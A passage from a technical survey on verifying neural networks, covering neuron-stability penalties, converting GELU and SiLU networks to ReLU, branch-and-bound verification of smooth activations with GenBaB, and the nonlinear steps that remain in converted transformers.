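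For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues added the penalty only in the last 20% of training (50 of 250 epochs). Doing the same on MNIST made little difference. This suggests that the penalty does not have to be present from the start, which is encouraging for conversion. But the earlier epochs already used adversarial training with ReLU, which most converted networks would not have had.

### Penalising the distance to stability

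Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studied a different use of the MILP encoding. A small network learns to approximate a function, and a solver then searches the whole input domain for the point where the network's output is lowest. Tsay penalised each unstable neuron by the smaller of |l| and u, and did not penalise stable neurons.

To compare this with the tanh penalty, write a neuron's bounds as m − r and m + r, where m is the midpoint and r is half the width. For an unstable neuron,

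min(|l|, u) = r − |m|  and  u·l = m² − r².

A neuron is stable when |m| is at least r, so Tsay's penalty is the amount by which |m| falls short of r. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the midpoint m away from zero or by narrowing the range.

The two penalties have very different gradients. The slope of the tanh penalty with respect to l is −u·(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)). For large |t|, 1 − tanh²(t) is about 4e^(−2|t|). With l = −5 and u = 5, the argument 1 + u·l is −24, so the size of the slope is about

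5 · 4 · e^(−48) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

In single precision, tanh(−24) rounds to −1, so a program that computes the slope from 1 − tanh² gets exactly zero. The computed slope is also zero for any symmetric bounds wider than about ±3.2. By contrast, min(|l|, u) has a slope of size 1 with respect to whichever bound is closer to zero. When the bounds tie, as with −5 and 5, the program can divide the slope between them.

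| Bounds | Size of tanh slope with respect to l | Size of min slope with respect to l |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.1, 5] | 3.9 | 1 |
| [−1, 1.5] | 1.2 | 1 |
| [−2, 3] | 0.0005 | 1 |
| [−5, 6] | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 |

The tanh penalty works well on neurons that are already close to stable, but has almost no effect on those whose bounds extend far on both sides of zero.

Tsay compared the penalties on networks trained from scratch. The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and a penalty weight of 0.001. The neuron counts and times are for Ackley, a two-input test function, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The errors are averages over three test functions, relative to training without a penalty.

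| Penalty | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Solving time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | over 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Absolute weights | 102 | 901 | 352 |
| −tanh(1 + u·l) | 122 | over 1,800 | 1.0 |
| min(\|l\|, u) | 83 | 36 | 1.3 |
| Width of bounds, u − l | 67 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 74 | 2.2 |
| Width and relaxation gap | 64 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The tanh penalty stabilised only three neurons, which Tsay attributes to its weaker gradient signal. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the largest weight tested, 0.01, left 120 neurons unstable without increasing the error, and a larger weight might have stabilised more neurons. The bounds also covered the function's whole domain and would have been much wider than those around a single image. This could explain why the same penalty worked for Xiao and colleagues.

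Training with the relaxation-gap penalty involves solving a linear program and penalising the difference between the network's output and the bound from the relaxed encoding. All 125 neurons remained unstable, yet the solver finished in 74 seconds, so tighter relaxations can make a network tractable without stabilising its neurons. But training took about ten times as long with this penalty, compared with about twice as long with min(|l|, u).

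Stronger penalties greatly increased the error. With a weight of 0.01, min(|l|, u) left only 35 unstable neurons and the solver finished in 0.1 seconds, but the average error was 6.5 times as high as without a penalty. The error rose partly because one box covered all inputs. A neuron that is stable over this box is affine for every possible input, and a network with only stable neurons would be one affine function. Local robustness is less restrictive because each image has its own box. A neuron can be active throughout one box and inactive throughout another, so it can be stable in both and still help to tell the images apart.

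### Comparing methods across verifiers

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, tested whether the gains depend on the method or the verifier. They combined three ways of stabilising neurons with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, then ran the verifiers α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum on the resulting networks. The study included 36,450 verification runs and used five random seeds for each training setup.

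The three methods were the tanh penalty, bias shaping and stable pruning. Bias shaping changes the biases directly. If a neuron's input ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, adding 0.2 to its bias shifts the range to 0 to 2.4 and makes the neuron stable. This also changes the network's function, which further training has to correct. Stable pruning removes neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero. The estimates of stability came from sampled inputs, interval bounds or linear bound propagation.

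For a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the tanh penalty with plain interval bounds raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points without lowering accuracy. With six such layers, symbolic intervals, which keep track of shared inputs, gave the largest gain, 55 points. Most neurons in a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 were already stable, so no method could raise the share much.

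The best combinations let a verifier solve up to 5.9 times as many problems at the same accuracy. MN-BaB could already solve all 50 problems for the two-layer network, but it became 14 times faster, or more than 30 times faster with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy.

The count of solved problems includes both proofs and counterexamples. Xu and colleagues chose radii at which the two were about equally common, so some of the gain could come from networks that were easier to refute. Still, the stable-neuron counts and the shorter times for MN-BaB suggest that stability helps other verifiers as well as the MILP solver used in the original experiments.

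The six-layer result also shows that the tanh penalty can work in a network of moderate depth. This probably depended on applying the penalty from the start of training, before the bounds could grow wide. A converted network would start with the bounds its earlier training had produced.

More accurate bounds were not always worth the extra training time. Linear bound propagation with tuned slopes made training with the tanh penalty take more than five times as long, and Xu and colleagues found it impractical for the convolutional network.

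### Fine-tuning a trained ReLU network

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence to conversion in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally, then fine-tuned copies of it with different methods.

Their own method needs no bounds. For each training image, it uses gradients to search for a nearby image that changes the neurons' inputs as much as possible. The loss then penalises the difference between the two images in both the hidden layers and the output. In the hidden layers, the method measures this difference using the cosine similarity between the two lists of neuron inputs, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

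Comparing a layer's inputs for two images by cosine similarity avoids the loose bounds that arise in deep networks, but it only approximates stability. If the inputs are (5, 0.1) for one image and (5, −0.1) for the other, their cosine similarity is 0.999, although the second neuron has switched off. The search also compares only two points in the box, so it cannot guarantee that a neuron is stable.

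The table gives results at ε = 2/255 for the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, which has about 165,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues tuned each method to reach similar accuracy, and some methods appear at two accuracy levels. α,β-CROWN ran on 200 images with a limit of 180 seconds per image.

| Fine-tuning | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
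| None | 77.6% | 10.0% | 5% | 1 |
| tanh penalty | 75.0% | 26.4% | 9% | 3 |
| Neuron consistency | 75.0% | 56.1% | 46% | 66 |
| Adversarial training | 69.6% | 54.3% | 51% | 79 |
| tanh penalty | 69.3% | 56.7% | 61% | 89 |
| Neuron consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 78% | 92 |

Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on most of the test images, so no verifier could have proved many of them robust. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the share of stable neurons from 5% to 51% without any explicit stability term, and 79 images were then proved robust. At similar accuracy, adding the tanh penalty raised the share by another 10 points, but the number of images proved robust rose only to 89. Adding neuron consistency instead raised the share by 27 points and the number of images proved robust to 92. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adversarial fine-tuning.

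At 75% accuracy, the tanh penalty did little to increase either stability or the number of proofs. A vanishing gradient would produce this result, but Liu and colleagues did not report the gradients. Neuron consistency did much better, but its output term also trains the network to resist attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability.

Verification can fail even when a high share of neurons is stable. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with almost two million parameters from scratch. At ε = 0.3, neuron consistency kept 52% of the network's neurons stable, while the other methods left almost none stable. But α,β-CROWN could not prove any image robust for any of the networks within two minutes. At ε = 0.2, it proved 46% of the images robust for the network trained with neuron consistency and at most 2% for the others.

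### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also started from trained ReLU networks, but replaced ReLU in some neurons with a line a·x + b, which is always stable. They ranked the neurons by how many images made them unstable and by how much they mattered to the output, as measured by gradients, and chose those that were often unstable but less important. They then fine-tuned each replaced neuron's own a and b, along with the network's weights, for 100 epochs.

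The original networks were adversarially trained for 200 epochs. The table compares them with versions in which half the neurons are linear. The perturbation radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and the verifier is α,β-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig, 7 layers, MNIST | 99.3% → 98.7% | 31% → 6% | 0.1% → 82% |
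| CNN-B, 4 layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% → 74.1% | 16% → 5% | 37% → 50% |
| ResNet-4B, 11 layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.7% → 60.1% | 20% → 6% | 0.8% → 38% |
| ConvBig, 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% → 62.2% | 18% → 4% | 1.3% → 39% |
| ConvHuge, 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 90.7% → 62.6% | out of memory → 4% | none → 28% |

ConvHuge has 17 million parameters, and its original version had too many unstable neurons for the verifier to load in 48 GB of memory. Grafting made complete verification possible but lowered accuracy by 28 points. On MNIST, grafting improved verification with almost no loss of accuracy.

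The choice of neurons explains part of this trade-off. When Chen and colleagues chose neurons in ConvBig for CIFAR-10 only by their low importance, accuracy stayed at 82% but the verifier succeeded on 2% of the images. Giving more weight to instability raised the verifier's success rate to 39% but lowered accuracy to 62%. In this network, many of the neurons that made verification hard were also useful for classification.

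Combining grafting with the tanh penalty raised CNN-B's proved share from 50.4% to 51.9% and its accuracy from 74.1% to 76.0%. However, the share of unstable neurons did not fall, and a penalty on absolute weights gave almost identical results. The improvement may therefore come from regularization in general or from the extra training, rather than from stability.

### A combined objective for conversion

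No published experiment seems to have used these methods while converting a smooth network to ReLU. Such an experiment could minimise a loss with three parts:

J = C(f(x′), y) + μ·‖f(x) − g(x)‖² + ρ·S(x),

S(x) = (1/n)·Σⱼ max(0, min(−lⱼ, uⱼ)).

The original smooth network g stays fixed. The ReLU network f starts with g's weights and trains further. C is the task loss for the correct label y, and x′ is an attacked version of the training image x. The middle term keeps f's outputs close to g's. S(x) is Tsay's penalty, averaged over the n neurons, with bounds computed for a box around x. The constants μ and ρ set the importance of the last two terms.

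The first two terms can conflict. If g is a normally trained classifier, small changes to an image can easily make it misclassify, as happened with the network that Liu and colleagues started from. Matching g's outputs throughout the box would then copy this weakness. The objective therefore compares the two networks only at the original image. An adversarially trained smooth network would be a better starting point. For properties other than robustness, x′ could be x.

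Loose bounds are likely to be the main obstacle in a deep network. If interval bounds are a thousand times too wide, as in the four-layer network that Mao and colleagues measured, a neuron whose input actually varies by ±0.005 could have computed bounds of ±5. The tanh penalty would give it no usable gradient. Tsay's penalty would give one, but much of that gradient would shrink weights to compensate for the loose bounds, which could reduce accuracy without making the neuron actually more stable.

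Starting with a small box and gradually enlarging it could help with both problems. If a neuron's bounds shrink in proportion to ε, a box one tenth the size reduces bounds of ±5 to ±0.5, and the slope of the tanh penalty rises from practically zero to 0.3. Xiao and colleagues similarly increased the strength of their attacks during the first half of training. Tighter bounds are another option, but they lengthen training. The consistency method needs no bounds, though a verifier would still have to confirm the result.

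Tsay's penalty can also fall without any neuron becoming stable, and this applies to any ReLU network. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. Bounds of [−0.5, 1] become [−0.005, 0.01], so the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.005, but the neuron is still unstable. The tanh penalty falls too, from −0.46 to −0.76. Dividing min(|l|, u) by the width u − l would make the penalty unaffected by this rescaling, although none of these studies tried it. A conversion experiment should therefore report the number of unstable neurons and not rely on the penalty.

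It is unclear how much fine-tuning this would take. Shvetsov and colleagues restored accuracy with a single epoch, which left the activation inputs mostly unchanged. In the stability experiments, Xiao and colleagues trained with the penalty for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues trained for 100 epochs after grafting. One epoch is probably too short to stabilise many neurons without losing accuracy. Developers who use λ-GELU hardening could apply the penalty while λ rises, which would give the weights more time to adjust.

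Weight sparsity is the easiest part to add. A penalty on absolute weights needs no bounds, and removing small weights afterwards takes almost no computation. When training from scratch, Xiao and colleagues gained a great deal from sparsity with almost no loss of accuracy, but even a small penalty greatly increased the error in Tsay's deeper networks. A converted network would need its own test of how much sparsity it can tolerate.

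Grafting may suit conversion better than its results on ReLU networks suggest, because a line can be closer to the original activation than ReLU is. Near zero, GELU(x) is close to x/2. At x = 0.2, GELU gives 0.116, the line x/2 gives 0.1 and ReLU gives 0.2. The line is closer than ReLU to GELU whenever |x| is below 0.67, and to SiLU whenever |x| is below 1.10. If a GELU neuron's inputs stay within the first range on all the training data, replacing its GELU with x/2 instead of ReLU would copy the original more closely and remove an unstable neuron. The line is a poor substitute for larger inputs. At x = 3 it gives 1.5, while GELU gives almost 3. Nobody has reported how many neurons in trained GELU networks have inputs that stay within such a narrow range.

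Any test of the combined objective would need a comparison run with ρ = 0 and otherwise identical settings, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of robust training. In the fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training alone made about half of the neurons stable.

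## Verifying the smooth network without converting it

A developer who needs proofs about a GELU or SiLU network can also leave the network unchanged and use a verifier that handles curved activations. The proofs then apply to the network in use, with no retraining and no loss of accuracy. Conversion is worthwhile only if it works better than verifying the original network directly.

GenBaB is the most developed tool for verifying smooth networks directly. Shi, Jin and colleagues present it in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It is part of α,β-CROWN and extends branch-and-bound to sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, and to the multiplications and divisions in vision transformers.

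### How GenBaB splits a curve

GenBaB starts with linear bound propagation, which bounds each activation above and below by lines over its input range [l, u]. For a GELU neuron with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line is a tangent, and the verifier tunes the point where it touches the curve, much as α-CROWN tunes the slope α for ReLU. When the range lies on one side of zero, the lines also have to allow for a change in how the curve bends, because GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses this fact to bound GELU's slope.

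If the resulting bound on the output is too low, GenBaB splits the range of one neuron at a point p, into [l, p] and [p, u]. For ReLU, 0 is the only sensible choice of p. For a curve, GenBaB looks for the p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For GELU on [−1, 3], the area is 2.3 before the split. Splitting in the middle, at 1, reduces it to 0.75, but splitting at 0.3 reduces it to about 0.33, because most of the bend is near zero. GenBaB precomputes these points for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This takes 82 seconds for a GELU model, and GenBaB reuses the table for every query on that model.

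GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the true new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it uses an estimate. During the first pass, it stores a pair of linear bounds on each neuron's input z in terms of the network's inputs. To score a neuron, it narrows that neuron's range, redraws the lines and carries the output bound back only as far as z. Suppose this gives

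output ≥ 0.3z − 0.1,  and the stored bound is  z ≥ 0.5x − 0.2,  with x between −1 and 1.

Substituting the second into the first gives output ≥ 0.15x − 0.16, so the estimate for this half of the split is −0.31. GenBaB computes this estimate for both halves and favours neurons with a large estimated improvement from splitting. BaBSR, an older heuristic designed for ReLU, stops the backward pass early and leaves out the linear term, which makes its estimates less accurate.

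After the split, GenBaB computes a proper output bound for each half. It updates the range of the split neuron and reuses the stored ranges of the others, which saves time but leaves some of them wider than necessary. It adds the condition that defines the half, such as z ≥ p, to the bound using the same kind of multiplier that β-CROWN uses for ReLU splits. The search then continues as it does for ReLU networks.

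### One GELU neuron, split several times

If a GELU neuron's input x ranges from −1 to 1, its output is −0.159 at the left endpoint and 0.841 at the right. The upper line joins these two points and is 0.5x + 0.341. The tangent at 0 gives the lower line 0.5x, which is 0.341 below the upper line everywhere.

After a split at 0, the upper line on [0, 1] is 0.841x. The tangent with the same slope touches the curve at about x = 0.46, so the lower line is 0.841x − 0.075. By symmetry, the gap on [−1, 0] is also 0.075. The split removes more than three quarters of the error, whereas a ReLU would have no error after the same split.

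To see what this does to a query, take a network with two neurons and a direct connection from input to output:

y = m + GELU(x) − GELU(−x) − x.

Since GELU(x) − GELU(−x) equals x, the output is always m. The same holds with ReLU in place of GELU. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately does not use this identity, so its lower bound on y is below m by the gap between the lines. In the table, each split is assumed to divide the range of x, which tightens the bounds on both neurons.

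| Equal pieces of [−1, 1] | Lower bound on y with ReLU | Lower bound on y with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m − 0.5 | m − 0.341 |
| 2 | m | m − 0.075 |
| 4 | m | m − 0.023 |
| 8 | m | m − 0.006 |

Two pieces are enough to prove y ≥ 0 for either activation when m = 0.1, but GELU needs eight when m = 0.01. Near zero the gap is about 0.1w² for a piece of width w, so a margin 100 times smaller requires about ten times as many pieces, and GELU needs over 600 when m = 0.000001. When m = 0, y ≥ 0 is still true, but the GELU search never ends. If there are several such pairs on different inputs, the numbers of pieces multiply.

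GELU has the smaller gap in the first row of the table, and its advantage grows on narrower ranges. On [−0.1, 0.1] the gap is 0.004 for GELU and 0.05 for ReLU. On [0.2, 0.6], however, ReLU is exact and GELU has a gap of about 0.014. Conversion therefore replaces small errors at many neurons with larger errors at the unstable ones, and a single split can remove each of these larger errors. Whether that helps depends on how many unstable neurons the converted network has.

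### What completeness means for smooth activations

For ReLU, completeness follows from the finite number of sign combinations. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that whether any algorithm can offer the same guarantee for networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski's problem is whether a procedure exists that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. They knew of no verification algorithm for sigmoid and tanh networks that is guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer.

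A positive answer to Tarski's problem would also settle SiLU, since x·σ(x) uses only the exponential function and arithmetic. It would not obviously settle GELU, because Φ is an integral that cannot be written that way. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and connects the general case to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

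The difficulty disappears if the user accepts a small tolerance. *Iterated Narrow Networks* considers a version of the problem in which the verifier must distinguish networks that come within δ of a forbidden output from those that stay more than 2δ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and tanh, as is exact verification for ReLU.

A user can try to close the remaining gap by reducing the tolerance and running the tool again. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes this for dReal, a solver that handles sigmoid and tanh, and warns that repeated runs may never produce a definite answer. This problem only affects queries whose minimum margin is exactly zero. If the minimum is positive, a search that keeps splitting every neuron, with exact arithmetic and no time limit, eventually reduces the error below the margin. If it is negative,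 a fine enough sample of the region finds a counterexample.

Trained networks will almost never have a margin of exactly zero, so the formal loss of completeness matters less than it first appears. In practice, the difficulty is that queries with small margins need many splits per neuron. Verifying ReLU networks is also hard when margins are small, as the timeouts in VeriStress-GT showed, but it takes at most one split per neuron.

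### Results on feed-forward networks

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers with different activations, using adversarial training with ε = 1/255, and verified them at the same radius. They removed images on which an attack succeeded and those that basic bound propagation could verify, then kept up to 100 of the rest. Each query had a 300-second limit on one graphics processor. In the table, 4×100 means four layers with 100 hidden neurons each. Each cell shows how many queries α,β-CROWN proved with tuned bounds and no branching, followed by how many GenBaB proved.

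| Activation | 4×100 | 4×200 | 4×500 | 6×100 | 6×200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | – | 16 → 24 | 43 → 64 | 39 → 50 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | – | – | 6 → 10 | – |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 2 → 35 | 4 → 22 | – | – |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 33 → 65 | 27 → 39 | – | – |

Branching nearly doubled the number of proofs on the two smaller GELU networks. The gain shrank with width, and 61 of the 100 queries on the 4×500 network were still open. The new heuristics also helped only on the two smaller networks. A simpler version of the search, which splits in the middle and uses an adapted BaBSR score, proved fewer queries than the full method on those two (64 and 54) and the same number on the 4×500 network (39).

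The size of the region mattered even more. For 4×100 GELU networks, branching raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. Wider ranges need more splits, and the five-minute limit was probably too short. For a small GELU ResNet with two residual blocks, branching raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74 at ε = 2/255.

The digit classifiers came from earlier studies, and Shi and colleagues suggest that these classifiers were not trained for robustness. Here the test used the first 100 images without removing the easy ones. The last number in each cell is the number of images on which the attack failed, which is the most any sound verifier could prove robust.

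| Network | Sigmoid, radius | Sigmoid, proved | Tanh, radius | Tanh, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 0.015 | 62 → 71 of 93 | 0.006 | 65 → 65 of 94 |
| 6×200 | 0.012 | 81 → 83 of 99 | 0.002 | 72 → 78 of 97 |
| 9×100 | 0.015 | 62 → 62 of 92 | 0.006 | 58 → 59 of 96 |
| Small convolutional | 0.014 | 84 → 92 of 97 | 0.005 | 69 → 75 of 98 |

The gains were smaller, and there were none on two networks. Shi and colleagues attribute the weakest results to initial bounds that were too loose for branching to tighten enough. Robust training therefore seems to matter for smooth networks, as it does for ReLU networks.

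These results may understate what is now possible, because the bounds have improved. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a line of any slope and shifts it until it lies entirely above or below the curve. For GELU on [−1, 1] and a slope of 0.5, this gives the same two lines as before. Because every slope yields a valid bound, the verifier can tune slopes freely, and a new activation needs no hand-made rules.

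On a convolutional digit classifier at ε = 8/255, the method verified 75 of 100 images with GELU and 76 with SiLU, compared with 70 and 47 for α-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, it verified 21 images with GELU and 23 with SiLU, compared with 14 and 5, although about 60 withstood the attack in each case. Kern and colleagues did not use branching in these tests. Better bounding lines should also help GenBaB, since it can work with any linear bounds, but tuning them took up to 1.7 times as long as α-CROWN on these GELU and SiLU networks.

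### Why existing ReLU results do not settle the matter

None of these experiments includes a matching ReLU network. Shi and colleagues did verify 46.2% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one convolutional ReLU network, but that network came from earlier work with different training, and its images had not been filtered to remove easy queries. The smallest GELU network's result of 82 out of 100 therefore does not show that GELU is easier to verify. The GELU ResNet has the same architecture as a ReLU network from an earlier study, but Shi and colleagues trained it themselves, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation either.

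*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports results for ReLU and sigmoid networks on the same three datasets. However, it measures the time to compute provable explanations of predictions, which involves many verification queries, and on two of the datasets the sigmoid network's timeout was five times as long as the ReLU network's. On CIFAR-10, where the timeouts were equal, the standard method took 28% longer for the sigmoid network, while the paper's own method took almost the same time for both. These results don't cover GELU or converted networks.

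### The trade and the experiment that would decide it

Conversion gives the verifier exact case splits and allows the use of tools that accept only piecewise linear networks. But the developer has to retrain the network and usually loses some accuracy, though the loss was small in the image classifiers that Shvetsov and colleagues fine-tuned. Somani found essentially no drop in performance on web text from training a GPT-2-sized model with LeakyReLU from the start. The developer also gives up any direct guarantee about the original network, because a proof rarely transfers after fine-tuning.

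A paired experiment could show which side of the trade is better. It would start with an adversarially trained GELU classifier of about the size that GenBaB can handle, such as 4×200, and produce three networks from it:

- the original GELU network,
- a copy converted to ReLU and fine-tuned,
- a copy that keeps GELU and receives the same fine-tuning.

The third network is needed because extra training can make a network more robust regardless of its activation function. A fourth copy, converted with a stability penalty, would test whether the methods in the previous section provide any added benefit.

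The comparison should use the same images, radii and properties for every network, and run α,β-CROWN on the same machine under the same time limit. The protocol can follow VNN-COMP, which Ladner and colleagues describe as using standard file formats for networks and properties, common hardware, and settings chosen by each tool's developers. The settings matter here because ones tuned for ReLU could put the GELU network at a disadvantage. The images should be fixed in advance, because removing those that are easy for one network, as in the GenBaB tests, would bias the comparison against that network.

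The main result would be the number of images the verifier proves for only one of the two networks. Suppose that out of 200 images, it proves 110 for both networks, 30 only for the converted one and 10 only for the GELU one. The difference of 20 is about three times its standard error, √(30 + 10) ≈ 6.3, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If an image counted as a success only when the network also classified it correctly, the comparison would also reflect the accuracy lost in conversion.

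When only the converted network has a proof for an image, attacking both networks would separate two possible causes. If an attack succeeds on the GELU network, conversion changed the network's robustness. If attacks fail on both, the converted network was easier to verify. Running times could also be compared on the images proved for both networks, and testing several radii per image would show whether verification slows down more sharply for the GELU network as the margin approaches zero.

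The total time also includes conversion. If conversion takes T seconds and saves an average of s seconds per query, it takes T/s queries to make up the time. One hour of fine-tuning that saves 20 seconds per query would take 180 queries to make up. For a handful of properties on a small network, running GenBaB on the original would be quicker overall, even if each query took longer.

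## Transformers and language models after conversion

Replacing the smooth activation with ReLU makes an ordinary feed-forward classifier piecewise linear, but not a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which updates each token's vector using information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each vector separately. ReLU conversion changes only the feed-forward layer, so the attention step is still not piecewise linear.

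### What stays nonlinear in a block

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) describes the steps of a GPT-2 block. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head applies fixed affine maps to each token's normalized vector to get a query q, a key k and a value v. In GPT-2 small, q, k and v each have 64 entries.

| Step | Calculation | After conversion to ReLU |
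|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, then scale and shift | Still divides by a varying number |
| Scores | sⱼ = q·kⱼ/8 for each token j | Still multiplies varying numbers |
| Softmax | aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of all such terms | Still has exponentials and a division |
| Head output | Sum of aⱼ·vⱼ over the tokens | Still multiplies varying numbers |
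| Second normalization | As in the first row | Still divides by a varying number |
| Feed-forward layer | Affine map, activation, affine map | Piecewise linear |

When GPT-2 small processes a full context of 1,024 tokens, the products in the attention step far outnumber the 38 million activations that conversion changes. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so each head has 524,800 query-key pairs. The model's 144 heads compute 75.6 million scores in total. Each score is a sum of 64 products, which makes about 4.8 billion products.

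The problem is much smaller if only the last token varies. The keys and values of all earlier tokens are then constants, so the last token's score with each earlier token is affine in its query. Only its score with itself multiplies two varying vectors. That leaves 144 × 64 = 9,216 products in the scores and the same number in the head outputs, along with 36,864 ReLUs and the softmax and normalization steps.

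Attention is hard to verify even without a feed-forward layer. Ataei considers a single attention head whose input tokens each vary within a box, and asks how large its output can get in a given direction. This problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

Attention is hard to verify when a query and a key vary together. Ataei proves that if their score can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The softmax alone does not cause this difficulty, because sorting the values is enough to find the worst case when the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within a range. An efficient exact method also exists for the case where the query is fixed and the other tokens vary.

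A converted transformer can be hard to verify because of its unstable ReLUs, its attention products or both. Stabilising every ReLU would still leave any difficulty caused by the attention products.

Verifiers can relax a product much as they relax a ReLU. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi and colleagues bound xy between planes. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

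xy ≥ c·x + a·y − a·c  and  xy ≥ d·x + b·y − b·d.

The first holds because (x − a)(y − c) is never negative, and the second because (b − x)(d − y) is never negative. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, both planes give −1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. Splitting the range of x at 0 reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. The same split would remove a ReLU's error completely. Further splits keep shrinking the product's error without removing it, as with GELU.

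### Gated feed-forward layers

In Llama and many other current models, the feed-forward layer contains a product too. Each hidden neuron computes two affine functions of the layer's input, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u. Conversion changes this to ReLU(g)·u, which is 0 where g is negative and g·u where g is positive. Since g·u is a product of two affine functions, the layer is piecewise quadratic. A second gated layer can raise the degree on each piece to 4, and every further layer can double it.

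In an ordinary layer, a stable ReLU is affine whether it is always active or always inactive. In a gated layer, a neuron whose g is never positive contributes nothing, but one whose g is always positive still contributes the product g·u, which the verifier has to relax. Stabilising a gated neuron therefore removes the need for this relaxation only when it makes the neuron inactive.

The activation penalty in *ProSparse* and the shifted ReLU(x − 1) that Mirzadeh and colleagues tried in Llama both make neurons more likely to be inactive, although neither ensures that a neuron stays inactive over a whole region. In the *Turbo Sparse* design, ReLU(g)·ReLU(u), a neuron is inactive if either g or u is negative.

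A single gated neuron shows the effect on branch-and-bound. Let

y = ReLU(x)·(x − 0.8),  with x between −1 and 1.

The lowest value of y is −0.16, at x = 0.4. After splitting the ReLU at 0, y is exactly 0 on the left and x(x − 0.8), which is still curved, on the right. The table shows the two planes' combined lower bound on the right after splitting [0, 1] further.

| Equal pieces of [0, 1] | Lower bound on y |
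|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.175 |
| 8 | −0.1625 |

Proving y > −0.17 takes eight pieces on the right, and a smaller margin would take more. This neuron is as hard to verify after conversion to ReLU as it was with GELU.

The MILP encoding from the first section no longer applies either, because it allows only linear constraints. Encoding the gate also requires the quadratic constraint y = r·u, where r is the ReLU's output, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). Some general-purpose solvers accept MIQCPs, but these are usually much harder to solve than MILPs. Llama-2-7B would need 352,256 quadratic constraints per token for its gates alone.

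No published study found so far verifies a converted gated layer. The nearest results are for LSTMs, an older kind of network that also multiplies pairs of varying quantities. Shi and colleagues tested two LSTMs for CIFAR-10 on 100 queries each, and branching raised the number of queries proved from 16 to 20 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other. These gains are small compared with those on vision transformers below. However, LSTMs also contain sigmoid and tanh, so the products may not be the main reason the gains are small.

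### An exact encoding with a different kind of attention

The remaining nonlinear steps can be replaced too, as Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did in *Are Transformers More Robust?* for a small transformer with ReLU in its feed-forward layer. They removed the division from the normalization, which makes that step affine, and replaced softmax with sparsemax.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to 0, with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 0.5 and 0, it gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while softmax gives 0.62 and 0.38. For scores of 1 and 0, sparsemax gives 1 and 0, while softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so yes-or-no variables can describe it exactly by recording the order of the scores and which weights are above zero.

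The products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values remain after conversion, so the verification problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). Liao and colleagues used this formulation to find the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction.

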